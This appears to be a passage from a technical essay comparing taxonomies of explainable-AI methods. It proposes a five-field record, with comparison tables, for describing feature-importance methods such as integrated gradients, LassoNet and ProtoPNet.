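These axes cannot properly express a change of architecture. Søgaard defines a method as something that takes an existing model and a sample of data, but a designer who adds a layer before training has no finished model yet. He does say that global backward methods may "modify or extend" a model's parameters, which could include adding gates. But then the jointly trained feature selection layer, its frozen-model version, LassoNet and weight-sparse training would all be global and backward, and the class would not show whether the designer had changed the network, the loss or neither.

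The word "local" can also mislead here. Reading the gates of a finished network requires no fitting, so by this definition it is a local method, even though the gates rank the inputs for a whole dataset.

### Merging the taxonomies

Speith suggests three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that records a method's stage, scope, functioning, result and output format, and whether it works on any model or only on certain kinds. A method can have several values in one dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate model and a feature importance method, though this is less convenient than a single label.

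The combined taxonomy can still hide differences between methods. Surveys had disagreed about how to classify counterfactuals and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept such as stripes. Speith puts the results of both under feature relevance, but suggests adding subcategories because a counterfactual concerns the model's own inputs and TCAV concerns concepts that the user defines. The functioning dimension includes architecture modification but has no value for a changed loss. A network trained with a monotonicity penalty would therefore be recorded as ante-hoc, without any indication that its designer had changed the loss.

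His second remedy is a searchable database of classified methods. It would save users from comparing surveys themselves, but someone would have to classify every new method, and contributors could still disagree, for example about whether integrated gradients is a perturbation method.

The third is a decision tree that leads users to a suitable method through a series of questions, such as whether the system already exists. Speith expects different fields to need different trees, especially where lives are at stake. A tree recommends methods rather than describing them, and its questions can be too coarse. For example, someone with an existing image classifier can use a class activation map only if the network has the right pooling layer.

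Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) attempted a larger merger of taxonomies in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on more than 50 surveys. They replaced the two-way division by timing with four categories: intrinsically interpretable models, "blended" models that are partly transparent, self-explaining models that output an explanation with each prediction, and post-hoc explanation.

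Some methods remain borderline even when a taxonomy has more categories. Schwalbe and Finzel list Semantic Bottleneck Networks under self-explaining models but describe the approach as post-hoc. To build one, a designer takes part of a trained network, adds a layer in which each value represents a concept, and trains a new final part on top. This work begins after the original training but produces a different network.

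### A record with five fields

A record can state such facts in five separate fields: when the importance was learned, what the designer added to the network, what the designer added to the loss, what the importance describes, and what someone with an ordinary trained network would have to train to use the method.

| Method | When learned | Added to the network | Added to the loss | What the importance describes | What must be retrained |
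|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Calculated after training | Nothing | Nothing | One prediction, compared with a baseline | Nothing |
| Jointly trained feature selection layer | With the network | One gate per input | Distance of the gates' sum from 1 | The whole dataset | The whole network |
| Frozen-model version | After the network | One gate per input, which the user can remove | L1 on the gates, used only to train them | The whole dataset | Only the gates |
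| LassoNet | With the network, as the penalty rises | Skip connection from the inputs to the output | Penalty on the skip weights, with a bound on the hidden weights | The whole dataset | The whole network, at a series of penalty strengths |
| Prototype network (ProtoPNet) | With the network | Layer that compares image patches with prototypes | Terms that pull patches towards prototypes of their own class and away from others | Matching regions in one image, with no score for each input | The network with its new layer |
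| Weight-sparse transformer | Circuits found after training | Selection of the largest activations | Nothing, but training keeps only the largest weights | Parts of the network that perform one task | The whole model |

The next table reduces each record to one label from Fan and colleagues' taxonomy. They classified integrated gradients and ProtoPNet, and the other four labels are based on their definitions. Their taxonomy allows more than one label, so where both ad-hoc classes fit, the table uses the one that matches the change contributing most to the result.

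| Method | Single label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Saliency | The choice of baseline |
| Jointly trained feature selection layer | Model renovation | The penalty, and the fact that the new part ranks the inputs |
| Frozen-model version | Saliency | The training of the gates, and the change to the model if they stay |
| LassoNet | Interpretable representation | The skip connection |
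| Prototype network (ProtoPNet) | Explaining by case | The purpose-built network |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Interpretable representation | The selection of activations, and the search for circuits afterwards |

The label "saliency" covers both integrated gradients and the frozen-model gates, but an engineer would use them very differently. Integrated gradients needs no training and explains one prediction at a time. The gates need a training run and give one ranking for all predictions, although Suwa and colleagues say the gates converge quickly compared with training a network from scratch. The two versions of the feature selection layer get labels from opposite sides of the taxonomy, even though both put a row of gates in front of a network. According to the records, they differ mainly in when the gates were learned and what else was trained with them.

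The field that records what the importance describes can also help users recognize unsuitable data. Suwa and colleagues designed their method for tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. In photographs, the same pixel may show a bird in one image and sky in another, so a single gate for that pixel would mean little.

Integrated gradients and gates differ in another way that neither label shows. According to Fan and colleagues, integrated gradients was designed to give an input the same score in any two networks that compute the same function. Gates can give different scores in such networks, as the rescaling problem shows. It is therefore worth recording whether the scores depend only on the function or also on how the network computes it.

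The record should name the main loss as well as the added penalty, because the loss can affect which inputs a network selects. *Sparse and geometry-aware generalisation of the mutual information for joint discriminative clustering* (2023), for example, uses the LassoNet architecture to cluster unlabelled data. The network still has a penalised skip connection and a bound on its hidden weights, but it selects the inputs that help to separate clusters, which may not be the ones that would best predict a target.

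Components that a designer adds to a network can also affect later analysis. *Sparse and geometry-aware generalisation of the mutual information for joint discriminative clustering* points out that LassoNet's hidden layers give an incomplete representation of the data, because some information reaches the output through the skip connection. A researcher who probed only the hidden layers could miss that information, and the label "interpretable representation" does not indicate this problem.

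In LassoNet's record, "the whole dataset" means the training data. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) argues that when there are many inputs and few samples, LassoNet tends to select inputs that are related to the target only by chance in the training data. An engineer comparing two rankings should therefore also note which data each came from.

ProtoPNet's record shows why three taxonomies classify it differently. Fan and colleagues call it explaining by case because it presents examples. Zhang and colleagues call it active because it changes the network before training, and global because the learned prototypes help explain the whole model. Schwalbe and Finzel call it self-explaining because it produces an explanation with each prediction. These classifications are compatible, except for the post-hoc label that Fan and colleagues attach to "explaining by case".

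Each record should cover one use of a method, so gates used on a frozen model need a second record if they stay in the deployed model. The weight-sparse transformer and the search for its circuits could also have separate records, because researchers can search for circuits in ordinary transformers too.

Where a method's category is doubtful, its entry should describe in plain words what the designer did. For example, it is debatable whether a limit on the number of non-zero weights counts as an interpretable representation or a model renovation. The description "After each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero" avoids that dispute and gives an engineer a way to reproduce the method.
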